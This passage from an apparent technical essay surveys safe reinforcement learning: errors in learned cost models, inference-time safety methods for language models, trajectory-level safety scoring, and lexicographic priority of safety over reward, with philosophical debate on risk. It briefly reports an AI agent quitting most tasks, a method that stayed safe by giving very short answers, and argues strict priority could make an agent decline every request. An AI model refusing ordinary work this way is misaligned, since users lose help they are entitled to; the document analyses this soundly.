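Enforcing a limit on average cost requires accurate cost values, but human comparisons mostly provide a ranking. Suppose nine runs each have a true cost of 5 and a tenth has a true cost of 200. The average is 24.5, which exceeds a limit of 20. If a learned model scores the nine runs correctly but gives the tenth a cost of 40, it still ranks all ten correctly. However, the average of its scores is 8.5, so training would accept the policy.

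The Bradley–Terry model makes this kind of error likely, because it estimates the size of a difference from how consistently people choose. If 99 per cent of annotators think a slow night is worse than a quiet one, and 99 per cent think a leaked password is worse than a slow night, both gaps in cost are 4.6. Measured from the quiet night, the leak's cost is then twice the slow night's, even if the company would put the ratio at a thousand. Asking people about gambles, as von Neumann and Morgenstern proposed, would reveal the ratio that asking which of two things is worse leaves out.

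Li and colleagues find the predicted error in simulated robots. True costs often have a long tail because a robot that hits one obstacle tends to hit more, but the costs inferred with the standard model are spread more symmetrically. Robots trained with that model exceeded the cost limit on average in three tasks. Their average true cost was 26.97 against a limit of 20 in a navigation task, and 41.85 against a limit of 35 and 50.78 against a limit of 40 in two harder tasks.

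Their remedy is to train the model to push the total cost of each run labelled unsafe above a margin δ instead of above zero, which lengthens the tail. Later in training, δ is adjusted until the share of runs the model classifies as unsafe matches the share people label unsafe. The true costs in the three tasks fell to 18.50, 34.86 and 37.51, all within the limits, but the robots earned less reward. Doubling the margin made the learned costs less accurate again.

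People in this set-up label whole trajectories as safe or unsafe, so they could label a trajectory unsafe because of how its steps combine, even if each step is harmless on its own. The learned cost can't represent that objection because it is still a discounted sum of per-step costs.

### Enforcing a learned limit while the model writes

Retraining a language model takes a lot of computation, so some methods leave the model unchanged and choose among its possible answers as it writes. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) applies Sootla and colleagues' budget method to text, where each new token may use up some of the budget.

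Ji and colleagues' system, InferenceGuard, generates several continuations of a few tokens each, keeps the most promising ones and repeats. A small extra network uses the language model's internal activity to predict whether the budget will last to the end of the answer and how good the finished answer will be. They prove that the earlier guarantee carries over to language models, so an exact solution with a finite expected cost almost surely stays within the budget.

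InferenceGuard kept 91.04 per cent of Alpaca-7B's answers within a budget of 10, and all of the answers from Beaver-7B-v3, which Safe RLHF had already made safer. The system can fall short of the theorem's guarantee because it searches a limited number of continuations with an imperfect predictor.

Even a perfect search would guarantee only that the *learned* cost stays within the budget. Ji and colleagues took their cost model from Dai and colleagues, whose cost models correctly classified between 85 and 96 per cent of test answers as safe or unsafe. If the cost model assigns zero cost to a harmful answer, that answer uses none of the budget and the theorem still holds.

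Adding costs token by token also depends on what each step's cost measures. If the cost model rates the whole unfinished answer at each token and the system adds up these ratings, a harmful sentence counts again with every token that follows it, so it adds more to the total at the start of an answer than at the end. Counting only the change in the rating at each token would avoid this. One of the competing methods in the experiments stayed safe mostly by giving very short answers, which is a natural strategy when every extra token can reduce the remaining budget.

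Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, use a penalty instead of a budget, scoring each answer by its reward minus λ times its learned cost. They choose λ in advance on a small set of prompts so that the average cost just meets the limit. The simplest version generates several complete answers and returns the highest-scoring one.

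In the example of three nights of work on a server, no λ singled out the policies the company wanted. The method avoids this problem because its objective also penalises departures from the original model's probabilities. Suppose the file agent originally chooses fast or gentle work with equal probability, and this penalty has a weight of 1. The best probability of working fast is 1/(1 + *e*^(λ−2)), which falls smoothly from 88 per cent at λ = 0 to 50 per cent at λ = 2 and 12 per cent at λ = 4. Each λ therefore has one best policy, and a simple search finds the λ that meets the limit.

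The guarantee covers only the average learned cost, so safe answers can offset harmful ones. It applies only when the method chooses among complete answers. Chittepu and colleagues describe using the same λ to guide the choice of each token as a heuristic.

When learned models scored the answers to 1,024 test prompts, choosing among complete answers gave the best balance of helpfulness and safety of any method that left the language model unchanged, although Safe RLHF did better. When GPT-4o-mini rated the same answers, changing λ hardly affected their safety ratings. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose helpfulness and safety ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned models. That is plausible, but one would also expect this result if λ mainly controls features that the learned cost model penalizes and other judges don't consider harmful.

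### Scoring an agent's whole trajectory

Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) note in *Reassembling Distributed Risk* that harm can be spread over steps that each look innocuous. Agents that use tools therefore need a score that covers more than one response. An evaluator can read the complete record of actions and results and give it a single safety score, which needn't be a sum over steps.

In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) used this kind of score to test whether agents become safer if they are allowed to quit. They ran 12 language models through 144 simulated tasks with tools such as bank accounts, medical records and door locks. The users' requests were well-meant but left out important details. Another language model read each full trajectory and rated it from 0 to 3 for safety, and separately for helpfulness.

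Telling agents that they could quit raised the average safety score by 0.17. A stronger instruction to quit if they couldn't rule out bad consequences or needed more information raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. A researcher who didn't know the test wrote the stronger instruction, so its wording was not tailored to the tasks.

The averages hide large differences between models. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72 per cent of its tasks, and its safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22 with almost no change in helpfulness. GPT-5 quit only 12 per cent, and its score rose from 1.78 to 2.11. Llama 3.1 8B never quit under the stronger instruction, and its score fell slightly.

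Scoring whole trajectories removes the sum within a task, but the researchers then average the scores over tasks. An average of 2 could mean that every trajectory scored 2, or that two thirds scored 3 and the rest scored 0. The score also comes after the task ends, so it can't stop an action by itself. The agent has to decide at each step whether to continue, using what it has seen so far.

The evaluator also sees only one task at a time. If the file agent sends half A during one request on Monday and half B during another on Tuesday, an evaluator who reads each trajectory separately has no reason to mark either down.

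## Ranking safety strictly above reward

Under a limit, an agent may do as much harm as the limit allows, and under a penalty it will do harm whenever the reward is high enough. A designer who wants neither can rank safety strictly above reward, so that reward matters only between equally safe options. This ranking is called a *lexicographic order* because dictionaries sort words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match.

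Suppose the file agent's catastrophe is losing the only copy of the accounts. We can represent each policy as a pair, its probability of avoiding that loss and its expected reward. The pair (0.99, 0) ranks above (0.98, 1,000,000), and (0.99, 5) ranks above (0.99, 4).

### Why one number isn't enough

If a single score put all such pairs in the right order, then at every level of safety *p*, the pair (*p*, 1) would score higher than (*p*, 0), leaving a gap between the two scores. Safer pairs would all score above this gap and less safe ones below it, so the gaps for different values of *p* couldn't overlap, and each would contain a different fraction. But there are more numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so no such score exists.

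The argument needs a continuous range of safety levels. If every action is either permitted or forbidden, one number per action is enough. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) compresses the agent's own value for each action so that every forbidden action scores below the best permitted one. For example, a designer could replace a value *v* of 0 or more with *v*/(1 + *v*), which is always below 1, and then add 1 if the action is permitted.

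Averaging causes a separate problem, even with only three outcomes. Suppose losing the accounts is worth −1,000,000, and keeping them is worth 0 or 1 depending on the reward. A gamble that has a one-in-two-million chance of losing the accounts and otherwise earns a reward of 1 is worth about 0.5 on average. That beats a certain 0, so the agent takes the gamble. A larger penalty only lowers the probability of loss below which the agent will take the risk.

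Strict priority therefore breaks the continuity condition. Shakerinava and colleagues cite a 1954 theorem by Melvin Hausner that doesn't require continuity. It says that preferences over lotteries satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence exactly when each outcome has an ordered list of numbers as its utility and the person ranks lotteries by comparing their average lists lexicographically. If continuity also holds, one number is enough.

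Different lists can give the same ranking. Rescaling an entry by a positive factor leaves the ranking unchanged, and so does adding a multiple of a higher-priority entry to a lower-priority one. For example, adding 50 times the probability of safety to the reward makes no difference, because the reward counts only when the probabilities are equal.

### The probability of safety, then the reward

Hausner's theorem doesn't determine how many entries the list needs or what they mean. Shakerinava and colleagues get exactly two entries from an axiom they call *Safety First*. It singles out an unsafe outcome *o*† and requires that, for any lotteries *p* and *q* over safe outcomes and any ε above 0,

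$$\varepsilon\,o^{\dagger} + (1-\varepsilon)\,p \;\prec\; q,$$

where ≺ means "is worse than". Any chance of the unsafe outcome, however small, is worse than the poorest safe alternative. Among safe outcomes, continuity still holds, so an ordinary utility *u*′ can rank them. The full utility is then

$$u(o) = \begin{cases} (0,\;u'(o)) & \text{if } o \text{ is safe} \\ (-1,\;0) & \text{if } o \text{ is unsafe.} \end{cases}$$

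The average of the first entry is minus the probability of catastrophe.

To extend this to sequences of steps, they add the memorylessness condition. Let *e* be a step that doesn't end the run, and let *u*₁(τ) and *u*₂(τ) be the two entries for the future τ that follows it. Then

$$u(e\cdot\tau) = \big(u_1(\tau),\;\; (1+u_1(\tau))\,r(e) + \gamma(e)\,u_2(\tau)\big).$$

An unsafe step ends the run with a utility of (−1, 0).

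Suppose the file agent tidies a folder for a reward of 3, then tries a repair that destroys the accounts with probability 0.1 and otherwise earns 2. The repair alone has value (−0.1, 1.8). With γ = 1, tidying first changes the value to (−0.1, 0.9 × 3 + 1.8) = (−0.1, 4.5). The second entry is the reward of 5 from a safe run times its probability of 0.9, because a run that ends in catastrophe adds nothing to this entry, even for rewards earned before the catastrophe.

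In a CMDP, the best policy may have to randomise, and it may depend on where the agent was likely to start. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that strict priority avoids both problems, because in any finite environment some deterministic policy is best from every state. They explain that the difference arises because a CMDP violates both independence and continuity, while strict priority violates only continuity. Under strict priority, the agent can therefore choose well in each state by considering only what might follow from that state.

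Their proof assumes that both entries have discount factors below 1, but the recursion above doesn't discount the probability of safety. The conclusion still holds if the reward is discounted. In each state, the designer can keep only the actions that achieve the lowest possible risk. This leaves an ordinary decision problem with one reward, which always has a deterministic policy that is best from every state.

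### A wrong cost stays wrong

Strict priority changes how the agent compares totals, but each total still builds up step by step. If preferences also satisfy temporal γ-indifference, each total is an ordinary discounted sum. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes such an agent, which chooses actions first by their expected number of norm violations and last by their reward. Each violation adds −1 to the top-priority total, which is therefore a plain count of violations.

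Ranking safety strictly above reward does not fix a badly specified cost. If sending either half of a password costs 0, an agent that puts safety first will send both for a reward of 0.01, because the leak has a total cost of 0. If each half costs 1, the agent will give up any amount of reward to avoid sending one harmless half, whereas a penalty would limit how much reward it gives up.

The two-part utility also treats all catastrophes as equally bad and assumes that nothing after one matters, so an agent that has lost the accounts would have no reason to spare the payroll. A utility with more parts can rank several harms. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses five: deference to people, keeping the off switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and, last, a bounded task reward.

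### One choice under three rules

Suppose option A avoids catastrophe with probability 0.999 and earns nothing, while option B avoids it with probability 0.9989 and earns 1,000. The risks are 0.001 and 0.0011. Here is how the choice depends on the rule:

| Rule | Option A | Option B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk at most 0.002 | within the limit | within the limit | B |
| Risk at most 0.00105 | within the limit | over the limit | A |
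| Risk at most 0.0005 | over the limit | over the limit | none |
| Penalty of 1 million per catastrophe | −1,000 | −100 | B |
| Penalty of 20 million per catastrophe | −20,000 | −21,000 | A |
| Strict priority | (0.999, 0) | (0.9989, 1,000) | A |

The agent will choose A only if the penalty exceeds 1,000/0.0001 = 10 million. Over 10,000 runs, option B earns 10 million more reward than option A and causes one more catastrophe on average, so the penalty in effect sets how much extra reward justifies one more catastrophe. No fixed penalty is large enough for every difference in probability. If the two probabilities differed by only 0.00000001, the penalty would have to exceed 100 billion.

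Strict priority has a practical advantage over a limit when nobody knows how safe the agent can be. No option here meets a limit of 0.0005, but strict priority still selects the safest one available. When zero risk is possible, strict priority and a limit of zero select the same option. Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate this with a path around a danger zone, where a penalty can instead produce a shorter path through the zone.

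Whether A is the right choice depends on the harm. Many people would choose A if the catastrophe is a death and the reward is measured in minutes of tidying, but choosing A seems absurd if the catastrophe is having to spend an hour resetting a password. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that strict priority suits only aims people refuse to trade off, and that such cases may be uncommon.

### When a weighted sum can do the same job

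Skalse and Abate ask when a single Markov reward can rank all policies in the same way as an objective that combines several rewards. Their Theorem 1 answers that if any single reward can do this, then a weighted sum of the original rewards can:

$$R(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,R_i(s,a).$$

They compare this to the economist John Harsanyi's theorem that, under certain conditions, a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

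A corollary shows that no single reward can reproduce a lexicographic objective if at least two of the objective's rewards are nontrivial and neither equivalent nor opposite to each other. A trivial reward gives every policy the same total, equivalent rewards rank all policies identically, and opposite rewards rank them in reverse order. If no two rewards meet this condition, only the highest-priority nontrivial reward affects the ranking.

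A weighted sum of safety and reward cannot rank safety strictly above reward. If reward has zero weight, equally safe policies tie even when one earns more. If reward has any positive weight, some policy that is slightly less safe but earns much more will rank above a safer one. Such a policy exists because policies can randomise, so the gap in safety can be as small as we like while the gap in reward stays large.

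The corollary is about ranking every policy. In a single finite environment, a large enough penalty can still make a lexicographically best policy optimal. Such an environment has finitely many deterministic policies, so their differences in safety have a smallest nonzero value, δ, and their differences in reward have a largest value, *B*. Any penalty above *B*/δ is large enough.

But the designer has to know at least a lower bound on δ before solving the problem. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* mentions earlier work that sets the penalty using measures of how controllable the environment is and how far apart its states are. A huge penalty may also make learning worse, as Sootla and colleagues found with their budget method.

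### Learning with priorities

Researchers have studied lexicographic reinforcement learning since 1998. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) extends it to neural networks and proves that its algorithms converge under certain conditions. One algorithm estimates a separate long-run value for each objective. In each state, it keeps the actions whose safety value is within a tolerance τ of the best, then picks the one with the highest reward value. Another trains the policy directly and uses adjustable penalties to keep the totals for higher-priority objectives from falling as it improves those for lower-priority ones.

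They compared these algorithms with three constrained methods on three simulated tasks, running each algorithm ten times per task. One task was a grid with unsafe squares, where random slips moved the agent 10 per cent of the time. On this task, one lexicographic algorithm was the safest but earned no reward. Strict priority should produce this result if every route to the goal adds some risk. Two other lexicographic algorithms were about as safe as two of the constrained methods and earned the most reward.

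In the hardest task, driving through a busy junction, every algorithm collided about as often as an agent acting at random, though all learned to earn more reward. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, because the agent improves on its second aim when the first is too difficult. But a car that can't avoid collisions probably shouldn't get better at crossing the junction. The algorithms also don't guarantee safety during training.

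*LPPG-RL* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the *gradient* of each objective, the direction in which a small change to the policy improves that objective fastest. The method replaces the gradient of a lower-priority objective with the closest direction that doesn't reduce any higher-priority objective. For example, if the safety gradient is (1, 0) and the reward gradient is (−1, 1), following the reward gradient would reduce safety, so the method moves in the direction (0, 1) instead.

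This direction preserves safety but doesn't improve it. To train every objective, the method therefore picks a priority level at random at each update and optimizes that level's objective while preserving those above it.

They tested this on a small map where the agent had to stay inside the boundary, avoid an obstacle and reach a goal, in that order. These are average scores over ten training runs, where 0 for the obstacle means never entering it:

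| Method | Boundary | Obstacle | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier projection method (2024) | 100 | −19 | 714 |
| Lexicographic PPO (2022) | 100 | −20 | 740 |
| LPPG without random priority levels | 100 | −12 | 704 |
| LPPG | 98 | 0 | 427 |

Only the full method avoided the obstacle. It was also the only one to complete every objective in two further tasks with a second goal. But under the strict order, its policy in the first task ranks last because it scores lowest on the top priority. Qiu and colleagues attribute the missing two points to leftover exploration noise and judge success by whether the agent completes each objective. This criterion is sensible, but it replaces strict priority with a set of thresholds.

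They also trained a simulated humanoid to stay upright, move forward and save energy, in that order of priority. Their method scored 108 for moving forward, against 62 for a standard algorithm with default weights, and had a lower energy cost (16 against 27). Its score for staying upright was slightly lower (543 against 571), but the difference is within the spread between runs. The method seems to have balanced the three aims better than the default weights did, which isn't the same as putting staying upright first.

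*LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent on recorded data, so the agent doesn't have to make dangerous mistakes in the real world. Training alternates between reducing the cost and increasing the reward, with a penalty that grows when the cost is over a limit. LexiSafe kept the average cost within the limit on all 12 simulated robot tasks. Its average reward was 0.79 on one group of tasks and 0.61 on the other, compared with 0.77 and 0.54 for the best of five competing methods.

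LexiSafe isn't strictly lexicographic either, because it ignores differences in cost below the limit. One competitor, FISOR, had a lower cost on all 12 tasks but earned much less reward, with averages of 0.46 and 0.40. An evaluator who ranked safety strictly first would prefer FISOR on every task.

A second version of LexiSafe handles several costs in order of priority. In a driving simulator, it met limits on both crashes and speeding regardless of which it ranked first, while a fixed weighted sum of costs and reward did not meet both limits at any crash weight the researchers tried. This result supports training in phases, but it doesn't isolate the effect of priority, because LexiSafe also adjusts its penalties during training and the weighted sum doesn't.

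### If every action carries some risk

In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010), the philosopher Michael Huemer argues that uncertainty undermines strict priority in general. He considers moral theories under which some acts are wrong however much good they do, and asks what they imply when an act only *might* be of the forbidden kind. Such a theory can forbid any act with a probability above zero of being wrong, only acts that are certain to be wrong, or acts whose probability of being wrong exceeds a threshold in between.

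Safety First forbids any extra risk when a safer option exists, and Huemer finds this absurdly demanding. Almost any act has some chance of breaking a forgotten promise, so an absolute ban on breaking promises would forbid almost everything. The file agent has the same problem, because opening a document might trigger a fault that destroys the accounts. If declining a request is even slightly safer, the agent will decline every request, and its reward will never affect its choices. A rule that forbids only acts certain to cause harm avoids this result, but it would almost never apply, because hardly anything is certain.

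One reply is to define the forbidden act so narrowly that the agent can be sure of avoiding it. The *doctrine of double effect* allows some harms that a person foresees but forbids harms that they intend, and people may know their own intentions for certain. Huemer answers that other parts of the rule can still be uncertain. If the rule forbids intentionally harming an innocent person, someone may be unsure whether the person they mean to harm is innocent. Similarly, a company could forbid its agent to run the delete command on any file that matters, but the agent may be unsure which files matter.

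*Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (Lazar and Lee-Stronach 2019) replies that absolutism can deal with risk by using ordinary expected utility theory. One way to do this is to put an upper bound on the value of the lesser good. Suppose saving a life is worth 2, and preventing headaches is worth at most 1 in total. Saving a life for certain is then better than preventing any number of headaches. But a 40 per cent chance of saving a life is worth only 0.8, so preventing enough headaches can be better.

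Designers can give an agent a bounded reward and a finite penalty for catastrophe that is larger than the bound. No reward can then justify a guaranteed catastrophe, but a small enough risk of one can be worth taking. Because the reward is bounded, further gains must eventually add almost no value, which may be wrong for an agent that serves thousands of people.

### Ties and tolerances

An agent that estimates safety would almost never find a tie, even between two equally safe options. To distinguish option A's risk of 0.001 from option B's 0.0011 with reasonable confidence, a designer would need about 840,000 simulated runs of each. With fewer runs, chance could easily determine which option looks safer, and the agent would give up a reward of 1,000 because of an estimation error.

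The usual remedy is to treat small differences in safety as ties, but this can make preferences cyclic. For example, a third option, C, might have a safety of 0.9988 and a reward of 2,000. An agent that ignores safety differences of up to 0.00015 prefers B to A and C to B, because each difference is small enough to ignore and the preferred option has the higher reward. But it prefers A to C, because A is safer by 0.0002.

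Measuring the tolerance from the safest available option removes the cycle, but the agent's choice between B and C then depends on whether A is available, even though it wouldn't pick A in either case. When all three options are available, only A and B are within the tolerance, so the agent picks B. When A is unavailable, B is the safest option and C is within the tolerance, so the agent picks C.

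Applied to whole policies, this rule is a CMDP whose limit is the lowest achievable risk plus the tolerance. Unlike a fixed limit, this limit adapts to what is possible, but the best policy may again have to randomise.

Applying the tolerance at every step is riskier, because small losses of safety can accumulate. Skalse and colleagues prove that the total loss on the first objective is eventually at most τ/(1 − γ). With τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, that bound is 1, which is no guarantee if the objective is a probability. To guarantee a loss below 0.001, τ must be below 0.00001.

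The proof of convergence to the exact lexicographic optimum requires τ to be smaller than the difference between any two actions' values, which a designer generally can't know in advance. Taken literally, this condition rules out exact ties, and without ties the second objective would never matter. The intended bound is presumably the smallest nonzero difference.

### Small risks that jointly exceed a threshold

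Another problem with a threshold on the risk of each act is that it can permit each of two acts but forbid doing both. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, imagine a skier who is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people. Nobody knows whether the skier is doing it on purpose, and the only way to save the ten is to shoot the skier. Suppose a theory absolutely forbids killing an innocent person but allows the shot if the probability of innocence is below 10 per cent. With two such skiers, each with an independent 9 per cent chance of being innocent, shooting either is permissible. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is about 17 per cent, so shooting both is forbidden.

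Huemer prefers an example about criminal trials, because many absolutists would allow killing even an innocent person who threatens others. Suppose the threshold is a 1 per cent probability of innocence, and courts convict only when that probability is at most a thousandth of the threshold, or one in 100,000, which is far stricter than any real court's standard. If a million convictions all carried that risk, at least one innocent person would still almost certainly be punished.

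Applying the threshold to whole sequences of acts would forbid any large justice system. It would also make the standard of proof in one trial depend on other trials. A juror who had already helped convict someone with a 4 per cent chance of innocence might need stronger evidence in the next trial.

Another reply is to apply the threshold to each potential victim separately. Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch take an individualist approach in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (2008). The criminal trials are then permissible, because no single defendant faces much risk of wrongful punishment. But Huemer shows that a simple version of such a rule can go badly wrong. With a threshold of 10 per cent, it forbids an attack with a 10.1 per cent chance of killing one innocent person, but permits destroying a city of a million people if a computer picks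 it at random from ten such cities, because each resident of the ten cities faces only a 10 per cent risk.

A lexicographic objective over a whole run avoids the problem of the two skiers because it compares complete policies. The problem returns when a company checks each action against a separate threshold, as with the 50 purchasing agents. A shared budget fixes this by making each agent's permission depend on what the others have done. Treating defendants this way would be unfair, because they are entitled to the same standard of proof, but purchasing agents have no such claim.

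Huemer's solution is to give up absolute priority. If a violation that is sure to happen has a large but finite weight *W*, then a probability *p* of that violation has weight *pW*, which is an ordinary expected penalty. An agent with this penalty would choose option B over option A whenever *W* was below 10 million, so the designer would still have to decide how bad the catastrophe is.
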